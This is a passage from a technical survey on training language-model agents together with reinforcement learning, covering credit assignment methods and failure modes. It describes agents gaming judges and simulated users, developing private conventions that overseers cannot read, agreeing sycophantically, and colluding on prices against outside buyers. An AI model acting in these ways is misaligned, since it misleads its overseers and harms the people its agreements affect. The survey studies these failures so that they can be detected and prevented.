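
π · (R_success − R_alone) ≥ R_alone − R_contribute

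where π is the probability that the partner contributes. Suppose the three rewards are 1 for success, 0.6 for working alone and 0.5 for contributing. The learner should then contribute only if its partner does so at least 25% of the time. With a frozen partner that contributes 20% of the time, it learns to work alone. By the researchers' analysis, two learners with the same rewards who adapt to each other would both contribute.

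In games of 10 and 20 turns, the learner tended to avoid contributing even when its frozen partner contributed 50% to 70% of the time. It was probably free-riding on the partner's contributions, since a partner that keeps contributing can reach the threshold alone. Park and colleagues calculated that two players who adapted to each other would contribute much more often, but they did not train such players.

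### Updating both speakers

Mutual adaptation doesn't always produce cooperation. In *Trust-and-Split*, speakers with separate rewards adapted to each other and became greedy. Updating both speakers tends to lead them to behaviour that is stable under their rewards, meaning that neither gains by being the only one to change. Contributing is stable in the two-turn game above, while being greedy is stable in *Trust-and-Split*.

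It also makes learning harder, because each speaker's partner keeps changing. A reply that worked well a hundred updates ago may now fail. Two separate models also take more memory. When Park and colleagues trained different models together, they had to limit the conversations to two agents and two turns.

One compromise is to freeze the partner first and update both speakers later. *The Alignment Waltz* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces WaltzRL, a method that trains two copies of an 8-billion-weight Llama model. The conversation agent answers a user's request. If the draft is unsafe or refuses a harmless request, the feedback agent comments on it and the conversation agent revises it. The researchers first froze the conversation agent while the feedback agent learned to recognise faults, because a well-trained conversation agent would have produced too few faulty drafts to learn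 from. They then updated both.

Keeping the conversation agent frozen throughout raised the average rate of unsafe answers from 3.7% to 5.1% and the rate of needless refusals from 7.6% to 14.2%. Part of this difference must come from the conversation agent's own training, since a better first draft needs less feedback. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the benefit of the two agents adapting to each other.

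### One model in both roles

Using a single model in both roles saves memory, and every conversation trains both sides. The partner is also always as skilled as the learner, so it is neither too weak to be useful nor too strong to learn from. But the updates for the two roles can pull the same weights in different directions, as Mao and Perrault found in their grid-world games.

The two speakers also share every habit. If the model tends to accept the second offer it hears, both roles will learn to make a generous first offer and a tough second one, which may fail with other partners. Testing the model with partners it hasn't trained with, called cross-play, can reveal this. The test is still needed with two separate models, since Sunder and colleagues' selfish agents were separate networks and still did badly when matched with agents from other pairs.

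### A pool of earlier versions

If a speaker practises only with the latest version of its partner, the two can cycle through the same strategies. A seller might learn to bluff about rival offers, then stop once the buyer no longer believes it. When the bluffs stop, the buyer becomes trusting again, so the seller goes back to bluffing. Practising with a pool of earlier versions breaks the cycle because the buyer keeps meeting earlier sellers that bluff.

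The benefit of a pool depends on the game. Piche and colleagues' speakers needed the pool in *Split No-Comm* but not in *Trust-and-Split*. A drawback is that only one side of each conversation provides training, because the stored partner isn't learning.

Earlier versions of one model may also be too alike to prepare it for unfamiliar partners, so a designer could add partners with fixed strategies, as Weis and colleagues did. For a negotiator, these could be partners that always hold out, always concede or copy the learner's last move.

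### Why a shared reward is hard to learn from

Suppose two support agents, A and B, are trying to find the right repair for a customer's boiler. The reward is 1 if they succeed and 0 if they fail. A can ask whether the pilot light is on, which raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.9. B can add a friendly remark, which makes no difference. If each does so in half of the conversations, independently of the other, the average success rate is 0.7. The table shows how much credit each gets, on average, in conversations where both speak up:

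| Words | Success with them | Success without them | Shared advantage | Counterfactual credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's question | 0.9 | 0.5 | +0.2 | 0.4 |
| B's remark | 0.9 | 0.9 | +0.2 | 0 |

The shared advantage is the success rate minus the overall average of 0.7, so it reinforces the question and the remark equally. A counterfactual comparison measures the outcome against what would have happened without each speaker's words, and gives all the credit to A.

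Errors in the shared advantage average out over many conversations, but this can take a long time. B makes the remark just as often when A hasn't asked the question, and the advantage then averages −0.2, so the two effects cancel. Over eight conversations containing the remark, chance typically moves the remark's average advantage about 0.16 away from zero, which is almost as large as the real effect of A's question. Over 800 conversations, the error shrinks to about 0.016.

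A shared reward therefore gives B no reason to stay idle, because the pair does better if B finds something useful to add. But once A's question has raised success to 0.9, B can add at most 0.1, and chance can hide an effect that small, so B may go on contributing nothing.

Takanobu, Liang and Huang (2020) made an early attempt to divide the reward by role in *Multi-Agent Task-Oriented Dialog Policy Learning with Role-Aware Reward Decomposition*. They trained a user agent and a booking system together, and split the reward into a part for the user, a part for the system and a part that both shared. To use this approach, the designer has to know in advance what each role should do.

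### One advantage for everyone: MAGRPO

*LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives every agent the same credit instead of dividing it among them. Its method, MAGRPO, has the agents attempt the same task several times. For each attempt, every agent's advantage is the reward for that attempt minus the average reward across all the attempts.

In one experiment, two small coding models wrote a program together without communicating, one writing a helper function and the other the main function. The joint reward gave points for valid code, for passing tests and for a main function that used the helper properly. On problems chosen because they divide naturally into parts, the trained pair passed 71.2% of the tests, compared with 40.1% for the untrained pair and 66.7% for a single trained model of about the same total size. On a standard set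 of problems, many of which don't divide well, the single model did better, passing 65.6% to the pair's 61.6%.

The agents developed several ways of sharing the work. In some programs, the helper function solved the whole problem and the main function only added a backup in case the helper failed. So one shared advantage was enough to teach the agents a division of labour, but the researchers didn't train the same pair with divided credit for comparison.

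MAGRPO samples several continuations at every turn, then several more from each of those at the next, so the number of model calls grows exponentially with the length of the exchange. With n agents, K samples per turn and H turns, it makes nK(K^H − 1)/(K − 1) calls. Two agents with four samples per turn need 40 calls for two turns, 680 for four and about 2.8 million for ten.

### Critics

A critic avoids this branching. It is a model trained to predict, from the conversation so far, how much reward is still to come. The advantage of a turn is then

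δ = r + γV(after) − V(before)

where r is any reward received on that turn, V is the critic's prediction and γ is the discount. In the boiler example, an accurate critic predicts 0.7 before A speaks, 0.9 after the question and still 0.9 after B's remark. With no discount, A's question gets +0.2 and B's remark gets 0, and nobody has to rerun the conversation.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Decentralized LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Actor Critic*, compare MAGRPO with two kinds of critic. A centralised critic reads both agents' histories, while decentralised critics each read only one agent's. Training discards the critics at the end, so the finished agents don't need to see each other's information. The figures are averages over five runs, and the Minecraft scores measure how closely the building matches the plan:

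| Task | MAGRPO | Decentralised critics | Centralised critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 93.5 | 95.4 | 95.2 |
| Introductions to papers | 93.1 | 94.1 | 95.0 |
| Coding, tests passed | 74.3 | 59.1 | 75.2 |
| Minecraft, building letters | 50.6 | 44.6 | 68.5 |
| Minecraft, building a house | 50.9 | 46.8 | 52.7 |

All three worked for the writing tasks, which take one turn. In coding, MAGRPO nearly matched the centralised critic but took about 5,000 training steps to converge, compared with the critic's 2,000. In the Minecraft tasks, which take four turns, branching required so much computation that the researchers cut MAGRPO's samples from four to two, which partly explains its lower scores.

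The decentralised critics did badly on the longer tasks because each had access to only half of what was happening. As the other agent learned, the same history began to lead to different results, so the critic's predictions became outdated. This would probably matter less in a conversation, where both agents have access to everything said and a decentralised critic lacks only the partner's private information.

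Conversation also suits critics better because each message can have its own advantage when speakers alternate. The agents in these experiments respond at the same time, so both still share one advantage per turn.

### Counterfactual credit: CCPO

Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) test the counterfactual comparison directly in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*. A Thinker reasons about a mathematics problem and passes its notes to a Solver, which gives the final answer. To find the Thinker's credit, they also have the Solver answer without the notes, and subtract that answer's score from the pair's score. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the Thinker gets +1 when only the pair is right, −1 when only the lone Solver is right, and 0 when both are right or both are wrong.

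The researchers can't treat the Solver the same way, because without a Solver there is no answer. The Solver's reward combines the pair's result with the result the Solver gets working alone.

The table shows accuracy on a test of 500 problems. In the last column, the researchers removed the Thinker from the pair trained with counterfactual credit:

| Model | Shared reward | Counterfactual credit | Counterfactual credit, Thinker removed |
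|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion weights | 60.0% | 61.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 51.8% | 53.4% | 52.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 75.4% | 77.6% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 78.0% | 79.4% | Not tested |

Counterfactual credit was better by 1.0 to 2.2 points. Across this test and four others, it did better in 13 of 18 comparisons and worse in five. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

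The last column also suggests that the gain didn't come only from a better Thinker. For Llama and the larger Qwen2.5 model, the Solver alone did slightly better after counterfactual training than the whole pair did after shared-reward training. Training the Solver partly on its own results may explain this.

Li and colleagues prove that subtracting the result the Solver gets alone doesn't change the average direction of the Thinker's updates, as long as that result doesn't depend on the Thinker's notes. In theory, counterfactual credit therefore trains the Thinker toward the same goal as the shared reward, though it can make learning faster or steadier. It doesn't always reduce the noise in those updates, because a single attempt by the Solver also depends partly on luck.

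In their second method, SEPO, the agents rate their own and each other's contributions. The agent with the higher rating gets slightly more of the credit if the answer is right and slightly more of the blame if it is wrong. SEPO did about as well as counterfactual credit. Two negotiators might lie about who helped, though teammates have little reason to.

### Rewards for useful information

Some messages are valuable even if the conversation later fails. In *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) reward agents for sharing and requesting useful facts. Their method, CoSIR, uses a game in which two to four agents must choose the best of four options. Each option is rated −1, 0 or +1 on five attributes, and the best option is the one with the highest total. Each agent sees only some of the ratings.

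A program calculates the probability p that each agent should assign to the correct option, based on what that agent has seen and heard. The agent's surprisal is −log₂ p, which is high when the correct option looks unlikely. A message is worth the total drop it causes in the listeners' surprisal. If it raises the probability from 1/4 to 1/2 for two listeners, it is worth 1 bit for each, or 2 bits in all. Repeating a known fact is worth nothing, and making up a rating brings a penalty.

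Questions are harder to score because they add no information on their own. CoSIR gives a question the value that a truthful answer would have, whether or not anyone answers. If a truthful answer to A's boiler question would raise the probability one listener assigns to the right repair from 0.5 to 0.9, the question is worth log₂(0.9/0.5), or about 0.85 bits. A second reward depends on whether agents use what they have heard when they choose an option and add up the ratings.

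The researchers compared CoSIR with the same self-play training rewarded only for the team's final result. In both cases, one model played every agent. They then tested the models on seven new tasks in ordinary language, which gave these average scores out of 100:

| Model | Before training | Final result only | Information rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50.4 | 52.0 | 54.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 47.6 | 47.8 | 51.1 |
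| Gemma-3-4B | 29.7 | 30.2 | 33.7 |

Adding the information rewards improved performance by about 3 points over training on the final result alone. In one task, Qwen3-8B agents disclosed 74.3% of their private facts, up from 68.5%. Across three tasks, agents ignored their teammates' input in 22.8% of conversations, down from 26.3%, but they withheld information about as often as before. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rewarding messages, because CoSIR also rewards correct choices and calculations. CoSIR also requires a game in which a program has access to every fact, so a designer could use it to teach general habits but not to score an open-ended conversation.

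MAPoRL includes a bonus for a different kind of useful message, a wrong answer that leads the other agents to a right one. With this bonus, the gap between helpful and harmful wrong answers, which also serves as a measure of success, widened by 17%, but only from 1.5% to 1.8% of cases.

### A reward for improving the partner's answer

WaltzRL rewards its feedback agent according to how much its feedback changes the conversation agent's score. An answer scores 1 if it is safe and doesn't refuse a harmless request, and 0 otherwise. Feedback that fixes a bad draft gets +1, feedback that spoils a good draft gets −1, and feedback that leaves the score unchanged gets 0. The feedback agent receives this reward only if it labelled the draft correctly.

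The main comparison is with an ordinary model trained alone on the conversation agent's reward. The last row shows what happened when Zhang and colleagues rewarded the feedback agent for its partner's final score instead of the improvement:

| Training | Unsafe answers | Needless refusals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.5% | 25.7% |
| One model alone | 12.2% | 8.6% |
| WaltzRL | 3.7% | 7.6% |
| WaltzRL, rewarded for the final score | 8.4% | 6.7% |

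Rewarding the feedback agent for the final score credits it for drafts that were already good, much as the shared advantage credits B's remark. This reward more than doubled the rate of unsafe answers, although refusals fell slightly. WaltzRL's lead over the single model also has a simpler explanation, since the finished system gets a second chance at answers the feedback agent flags.

### Is it worth dividing the credit?

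An undivided advantage can be enough, even for teams larger than a pair. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) used one to train teams of up to nine agents, all running the same model, and the teams improved. They also cite earlier work with other kinds of agents, in which training on the team's reward alone matched methods designed to divide credit. Large batches of conversations help because they average out the noise.

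Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 has a lead agent that can create up to 100 sub-agents. According to Zarov and colleagues, Moonshot froze the sub-agents and trained only the lead, because it was unclear which agent deserved credit and training them all was unstable. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) instead describes a stage with frozen sub-agents followed by joint training. According to the survey, the reward combined task performance with bonuses for working in parallel and for finishing, and the weight on both bonuses changed during training. Moonshot hasn't published the full method.

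*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a lead agent that creates teammates and exchanges messages with them. The reward combines task performance, a bonus for delegating and communicating, and a penalty for delay. Delay is measured as the length of the longest chain of steps that must run one after another, so needless waiting increases the penalty but useful parallel work does not. Without the penalty, agents could earn the bonus by sending messages that help nobody.

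On a programming test, DeepSeek's teams completed 30.0% of attempts almost perfectly within eight hours, compared with 20.4% for a single agent. These figures are preliminary and compare the best team configurations with the best single-agent ones. They don't measure how much the bonus contributed.

The case for dividing credit is weaker with two speakers than with a team of nine, because fewer participants could have caused the result. It is stronger when conversations are long or when one speaker does most of the task.

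### When the speakers' values conflict

All of these credit methods were developed for fully cooperative settings, where the agents may have different roles and information but want the same result. The MAGRPO paper states that none of its agents is self-interested. When the speakers want different things, some of these methods still work, but others train the wrong behavior.

Take the bike negotiation again, starting from the $65 deal. Rowan's agent offers the painting and then argues for a price of $55, which Celine's agent accepts only because of the painting. Comparing the final deal with what would have happened without each message gives these credits:

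| Message from Rowan's agent | Summed reward | Separate reward |
|---|---|---|
| Offers the painting | 15 | 5 |
| Argues for $55 | 0 | 10 |

Dividing the credit makes each reward more precise, but it doesn't make a summed reward more like a separate one. Under the summed reward, the argument over price still gets no credit. The credits can also overlap. Rowan's own score rises by only 5, from 20 to 25, but the two separate-reward credits add up to 15 because the second message works only after the first.

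Removing a whole speaker, as CCPO removes the Thinker, doesn't help divide the credit here. There is no deal if either Rowan or Celine is removed, so each would get credit for all 65 points. The designer has to remove or replace single messages instead, and generate a new continuation each time.

Information rewards carry a greater risk. If Celine's agent reveals that she would accept $35, the message earns a high score because it tells Rowan's agent a great deal, but Celine will probably get a worse price. Rewarding this makes sense only if the designer cares about the pair's result, and even then the speaker could be easy to exploit later. Telling the other side which items matter most is often safer, since it helps both sides find trades like the one involving the painting. WaltzRL's reward has a similar problem, because rewarding the seller's agent for improving the buyer's score would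 make it work for the buyer.

Critics should adapt most easily, since they only predict a score. Separate rewards would need a critic for each speaker's result, while a joint reward would need one critic for the pair's result. Either kind could take both sides' private limits as input during training without revealing them to the speakers. However, Liu and colleagues tested their critics only on teams, so it is unknown how well such critics would predict the result of a negotiation in which both sides are learning to outmanoeuvre each other.

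## How a pair can raise its score without serving either speaker

Even when every message gets the right credit, training reinforces only what the score measures. Two speakers can raise their score by using a private code, writing what the judge likes, agreeing too readily or exploiting the habits of a simulated partner. All of this can happen under separate rewards too, but a joint reward makes some of it worse.

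### Private conventions

Agents that learn only to complete a task gradually lose the grammar and meanings of ordinary language. Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) call this language drift in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*. It happens because a message only has to work on its listener. If the listener is also learning, any signal works as long as both agents come to interpret it the same way.

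*Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (Kottur, Moura and colleagues, 2017) shows this with two small neural networks. The answerer sees one of 64 possible objects, each with one of four colours, one of four shapes and one of four styles. The questioner can't see the object but has to name two of its attributes, such as its colour and style. They exchange single symbols for two rounds. Both get 1 point if the questioner is right and lose 10 if it is wrong.

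With 64 symbols each, the pair scored almost perfectly in training. However, the answerer mostly ignored the questions and gave each object its own two-symbol code. On objects held back from training, for which they had no code, the pair succeeded only 25.6% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing. When the researchers cut the vocabularies to 3 and 12 symbols, the code was still hard to interpret because the answerer's second symbol had no meaning without its first. The symbols kept fixed meanings only after the researchers limited the answerer to four of them and erased its memory between rounds.

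Drift comes from updating both speakers on results alone, not from the joint reward. Kottur and colleagues' agents had the same goal, so separate rewards would have reinforced the same code. Lewis and colleagues scored each negotiator on its own points and still saw drift when they updated both. A joint reward can worsen drift when the speakers' interests conflict, because it rewards them for developing informative messages, as in Cao and colleagues' game.

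A language model already uses English when training starts, so its drift can be harder to notice. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (2020) describes "pragmatic drift" as the most severe kind, in which two agents that learn together develop their own way of using language. For example, the buyer's agent might learn to take "I'd have to ask my wife" to mean that the seller will accept $35, even though every sentence would still pass as English. Checks on wording can also miss changes in behaviour. In *SCARCE* (2026), negotiating language models visibly changed their behaviour over repeated runs, but the phrasing of their private reasoning hardly changed.

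One remedy is to keep training on human language. Lewis and colleagues froze the partner and also retrained their agent on human dialogues after every four reinforcement learning updates. The agent still became slightly worse at predicting what people would say, though they note that this could reflect a different strategy rather than worse language. Lu and colleagues repeatedly copy the agent, train the copy on the task, and have the original imitate the copy's messages. This reduced drift and improved task performance in both of their test games. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* instead has a language model write several candidate messages and uses the task reward only to choose among them. This method worked better with people than the others the paper compares.

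Cross-play, which matches players from separately trained pairs, can reveal a private convention. The idea comes from *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020). Suppose two players must choose the same door without talking. Five identical doors are worth 10 points each and a sixth, painted red, is worth 9. A pair that trains together will settle on one of the identical doors and score 10. But two players from different pairs will choose the same door only one time in five, for an average of 2 points.

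Other-play prevents this by shuffling the labels of the identical doors for one player during training. Choosing one of those doors then averages 2 points in training as well. The red door always scores 9, so the players learn to choose it, which also works with strangers. The method produced agents that could play Hanabi, a cooperative card game, with unfamiliar AI partners and with people.

Other-play requires a list, before training starts, of which things are interchangeable, and nobody has such a list for English. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) also shows that independently trained agents may choose incompatible strategies when several do equally well in other-play.

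In a cross-play test, a designer trains several pairs from different random starting points, then matches the buyer from one pair with the seller from another. If scores fall sharply, the original pairs had probably adapted to each other in ways that don't work with other partners. Even if scores don't fall, the speakers may still share a convention, because runs that begin from the same language model can develop the same habits.

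### Pleasing the judge

The model that Jiang and colleagues trained in all roles learned to repeat its instructions, mix languages and copy other players' messages, because some of the conversations in which it did so ended well.

They used three measures against this. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model to imitate good conversations. During reinforcement learning, GPT-5 checked whether each message was natural, showed some reasoning, followed the required format and avoided known faults. A message that failed got a reward of zero for that turn, even if the conversation ended well. They also stopped training when many messages failed the check or when the model's choice of words kept becoming more random. They report that training easily failed without these measures.

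The filter catches only the faults on its list, so a fluent message that flatters the judge can pass. A more exact check is possible when a conversation has a measurable result. *LOGIGEN* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trains customer-service agents to change a database correctly. After each action, a program compares the database with the correct final version. If the action makes the match worse, the program lowers that action's advantage, even if the conversation eventually succeeds.

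Suppose a task requires four changes to the database and the agent undoes one it had already made. That action moves the database a quarter of the way back, so the program subtracts 0.25. If the whole conversation has an advantage of 0.8, this action gets 0.55. In tests, the correction helped a model with 8 billion weights learn faster and score higher, but it made less difference to one with 32 billion.

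This failure can also happen with separate rewards, as it did in Jiang and colleagues' social conversations, where each role had its own score. A joint reward makes it worse, because a speaker can get credit for nonsense when its partner rescues the conversation. Zero-sum games are an exception. In Werewolf, one team always wins, so a reward for winning reinforces the winners' messages however badly both teams play. Adding the two teams' scores would reinforce neither team's messages, because the sum is the same whichever team wins.

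To detect this failure, a designer can have a different judge score the finished model. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) used two open models as judges in training and three commercial models in their main automated test. They used different judges because a model trained against one judge can overfit to that judge's biases. If the training judge's scores rise but the new judges' scores don't, the model has probably overfit to the training judge. If both rise, the judges may still share a bias, such as favoring long answers.

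### Agreeing too soon

A joint reward that gives zero for no agreement makes agreement valuable in itself. Suppose two speakers have found a mediocre compromise worth 3 points. If they keep talking, they will either find a plan worth 5 or run out of time and get nothing. Continuing raises their expected score only if the chance of finding the better plan is above 60%. The speakers may therefore settle early even when one of them would have preferred to keep looking.

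When one policy plays both parts, it can also reach agreement by weakening the personas. If the speaker who is supposed to be frugal stops caring about money, the argument about the budget is over. How much this costs depends on the reward:

- **Separate reward:** The frugal speaker loses points by its own original standard, so training discourages the change.
- **Summed reward:** The frugal speaker still loses points, but its partner's gain can outweigh the loss.
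- **Outside standard:** The change costs nothing unless the judge also checks that the speakers kept to their personas.

A joint reward therefore makes this failure worse, but it isn't the original cause. *MASCOT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in groups of language models not trained on any joint reward. In "persona collapse", the agents go back to sounding like the same generic assistant. In "social sycophancy", they put being agreeable ahead of contributing anything new.

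A pair that agrees more often can also look as if it is negotiating better. In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2024), GPT-3.5 practised negotiating with itself until it reached a deal in 96.4% of games in which the players' interests partly conflicted. Most of its improvement came from reaching more deals. Its self-play scores also seemed to rise among the games that got as far as a proposal, but that gain did not carry over to games with people. More deals are a benefit if the earlier failures were mistakes, such as the invalid proposals GPT-3.5 often made before training, but not if one side should have walked away.

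### Training the personas first

Wang and colleagues address this problem by training the personas before rewarding the group. They built groups of three or four speakers to support a user in an emotional conversation or a work meeting. The meeting group includes one agent that records decisions and another that criticises.

1. For each persona, the model writes eight replies to the same situation, and GPT-4o rates how well each one fits the persona. A small reward model learns from pairs of replies with clearly different ratings.
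2. Reinforcement learning trains the speakers to score well on that reward model.
3. The researchers freeze the speakers and train a separate director, which chooses who speaks next and tells them what to do. The director's reward depends on the quality of the whole conversation, with a bonus if different personas contribute and a penalty if they don't.

The group reward can't weaken the personas here because it never updates the speakers. In emotional conversations, the trained groups scored 6.6 to 14.1 points higher on persona consistency than the best competing system, depending on whether the user's mood was positive, negative or neutral. In work meetings, they scored up to 10.6 points higher on useful contributions. People who compared responses preferred MASCOT to each of two competing systems about 69% of the time.

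Removing the persona training lowered consistency from 76.6 to 72.3 and the quality of emotional support from 72.8 to 65.1. Removing the director's training lowered useful contributions only from 71.3 to 70.1. That version also chose speakers at random, so even this small drop isn't due only to removing the group reward.

The researchers also measured how much the agents repeated each other. On a scale where 1 means identical wording, MASCOT's agents scored 0.32, compared with 0.55 for agents that had only instructions and examples. Agents trained to imitate GPT-4o's conversations scored even lower, at 0.18, but they contradicted one another the most and got the worst ratings overall. Different wording alone therefore doesn't show that the personas are working as intended.

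These results support training personas first, but they don't show how the group reward would have changed the speakers, because nobody trained a version of MASCOT in which that reward updated them. The speakers also all wanted to help the same user. Freezing two speakers whose goals conflict would protect their personas but also stop them from learning to negotiate. A designer could instead keep updating them and add the persona score to each speaker's reward.

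To test for premature agreement, a designer can include conversations that should end without a deal. If Rowan will pay at most $50 and Celine won't accept less than $60, any sale leaves at least one of them worse off. A pair that still agrees on a price has learned to agree for its own sake. To test for persona collapse, a reader can try to identify each speaker in a transcript with the names removed.

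### Practising on one simulated partner

Zeng and colleagues call over-fitting to a simulated partner "user-simulator hacking". To study it, they trained a model with 32 billion weights to serve simulated customers played by DeepSeek-V3.2. They set the simulator's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words, to 0.1 in one run, making the customers' replies very predictable, and to 1.0 in the other.

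The agent trained with predictable customers earned higher rewards and learned faster than the agent trained with more varied ones. The researchers then tested both on a customer-service benchmark with GPT-4.1 playing the customers. In the retail tasks, the first agent's score peaked after 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply. It did not fall when DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customers, so the agent had become worse only with an unfamiliar partner. The second agent remained stable or kept improving with GPT-4.1 and eventually did better than the first.

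An objective reward doesn't prevent the problem. The reward in this experiment came from the database rather than a judge's opinion, but an agent can still learn phrasings that make one particular simulator reveal extra hints.

Simulators are often too agreeable as well. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, found that simulators that had only instructions to follow would accept wrong answers or reveal the right one too early. They also prove a limit on how far this can mislead training:

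|J_real − J_sim| ≤ R · Σ (H − i) · δᵢ

J_real and J_sim are the agent's average total reward with real and simulated users, R is the largest possible reward per turn, and H is the number of turns. The term δᵢ measures how much the simulator's replies differ from a real user's at turn i, counting from zero. Earlier differences count for more because they affect more of the conversation. If δ is the same at every turn, the limit on the gap between J_real and J_sim is 15Rδ for five turns and 55Rδ for ten, though the actual gap may be much smaller.

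In their experiments, a small model learned to help with editing documents and solving mathematics problems. They compared an agreeable simulator with one they had trained to be more demanding:

| Training | Editing, overlap with the target text | Mathematics, correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.2 | 82.3% |
| With the agreeable simulator | 26.1 | 89.3% |
| With the more demanding simulator | 34.6 | 91.5% |

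After practising with the agreeable simulator, the model was worse at editing than it was with no training. Wang, Yuan and colleagues describe the demanding simulator as aligned with human behaviour, but its training conversations came from a much larger language model. The results therefore show that a less agreeable simulator helps, but they are weaker evidence of how the model would do with real people.

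Suh and colleagues did test their assistants on people. They trained one assistant with a language model that had instructions to play a user, and another with a model fine-tuned on messages that real users had sent to chatbots. The table shows each assistant's average score out of 100 with different simulated users:

| Simulated user in the test | Untrained assistant | Trained with the role-player | Trained with the fine-tuned simulator |
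|---|---|---|---|
| The role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| The fine-tuned simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| A second fine-tuned simulator, new to every assistant | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

The two trained assistants look equally good when tested with the role-player, and a difference appears only when the simulated user changes. The researchers then had 283 people use the assistants for writing tasks. People chose the assistant trained with the role-player over the untrained one 50.6% of the time, which is no better than chance. They chose the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator 58.1% of the time.

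The first assistant gained about 12 points even with the unfamiliar simulators, but people showed no preference for it. The judges used in training gave these scores, so the assistant may have gained some of the points by learning what those judges reward. The people also did a narrower range of tasks.

A larger role-player model didn't significantly improve the assistant in an automated test, but a larger fine-tuned simulator did. Giving the role-player a real user's opening message or a more specific persona helped but didn't close the gap.

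Later work found a smaller effect. Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026), in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, trained an assistant with several kinds of simulator and measured the share of items it satisfied on each task's checklist. Training raised this share from 28.8% to between 39.8% and 41.4%, depending on the simulator and the source of the reward. Every simulated conversation began with a real user's message, which may have made the simulators more alike.

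Reinforcement learning can also make the simulator itself worse. In *MIMESIS* (2026), simulators trained this way directly from a general language model soon began to decline on many of 23 tasks. Simulators that had first learned from examples of users' messages were usually more stable. Each curve in the comparison comes from a single run, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

An assistant can over-fit to a simulated user even without a joint reward. In all the experiments with trained assistants, only the assistant learned from the reward, and the simulated user stayed fixed. If the simulated user also learned from a joint reward, training would reinforce it for being easy to satisfy, which would probably make the over-fitting worse.

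### Testing each speaker separately, and with people

A rise in the pair's total score can hide a loss for one speaker, so a designer should score each speaker separately against the values written down before the conversation and compare both scores with those from before training. If the pair was trained against an outside standard, these are two extra scores that the training never used.

The judge for this test should not have supplied rewards or filtered messages in training, and its scores need checking against people's. On 909 conversations that people had rated, scores from Naous and colleagues' best simulator correlated with the human ratings at only 0.40, and scores from simulators working from instructions alone correlated at 0.24 to 0.34. Scores this inaccurate may be useful for comparing averages over many conversations, but they are a poor guide to whether a particular person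 was satisfied.

The strongest test is to replace one agent with a person. One person can play the buyer with the trained seller, and another can play the seller with the trained buyer. The researcher records both sides' results, including conversations that end without a deal. Reading transcripts, as MASCOT's human evaluators did to compare responses, takes less work but is less informative, because a reader may not notice that an agent ignores questions or depends on a convention that only its partner understands.

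These tests need many conversations. Suh and colleagues collected at least 450 choices for each pair of assistants, and their results were still uncertain by about ±4 percentage points. Halving that would take roughly four times as many choices. Their participants chose their own writing topics so they would care about the result. Someone playing a buyer with an assigned limit of $85 has less at stake than someone spending their own money, and may accept a deal that a real buyer would refuse.

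## When the pair's cooperation harms people outside the conversation

A pair can serve both speakers well and still harm people who took no part in the conversation. Suppose another employee is selling a folding bike like Celine's. If the two sellers' agents talk first and agree not to go below $80, both sellers do better and Rowan pays more. A summed reward for the sellers' agents would reinforce that agreement, just as a summed reward for Rowan's and Celine's agents reinforces closing a deal.

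Both conversations involve cooperation, but the second is collusion because the sellers agree on a minimum price and gain at Rowan's expense. When Rowan buys from Celine, the gain comes from moving the bike to someone who values it more. Almost any deal leaves somebody worse off (a third employee may have wanted the bike), so judging the harm requires a baseline. Economists usually compare the result with what outsiders would have got if the sellers had competed.

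### Two sellers and their buyers

A simple Cournot market shows how large the harm can be. Two sellers make the same product at no cost, and each chooses how much to produce. The price is 12 minus their total output.

If the first seller makes q₁ units and the second makes q₂, the first earns q₁(12 − q₁ − q₂), which is highest when q₁ = (12 − q₂)/2. When both sellers follow this rule, each makes 4 units, the price is 4 and each earns 16. The buyers gain too, since some would have paid almost 12 for a unit that cost them 4. Their savings over all 8 units total ½ × 8 × 8 = 32.

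If the sellers maximise their joint profit instead, they choose the total output Q that maximises Q(12 − Q), which is Q = 6. The price rises to 6, each seller earns 18, and the buyers' gain falls to ½ × 6 × 6 = 18. The sellers gain 4 in total, while the buyers lose 14. The other 10 of the buyers' loss goes to nobody, because the sellers have stopped making two units that buyers wanted.

| Output of each seller | First seller's profit | Second seller's profit | Buyers' gain | Total |
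|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 54 |
| 3 and 4 | 15 | 20 | 24.5 | 59.5 |
| 4 and 4 | 16 | 16 | 32 | 64 |

The two profit columns form a prisoner's dilemma in which making 4 units means defecting. A designer who looked only at those columns would treat making fewer units as cooperation and use a joint reward to encourage it. The reward would reduce output as intended, but buyers would be worse off.

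Combining the sellers' scores in another way doesn't help. The minimum and the Nash product are also highest when each seller makes 3 units, since neither counts the buyers. Giving the partner's profit a weight w below 1 helps only partly, since each seller then makes 12/(3 + w) units. At w = 0.5, the buyers' gain is about 23.5, so half the weight causes more than half of the loss they suffer at w = 1.

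### Collusion with separate goals

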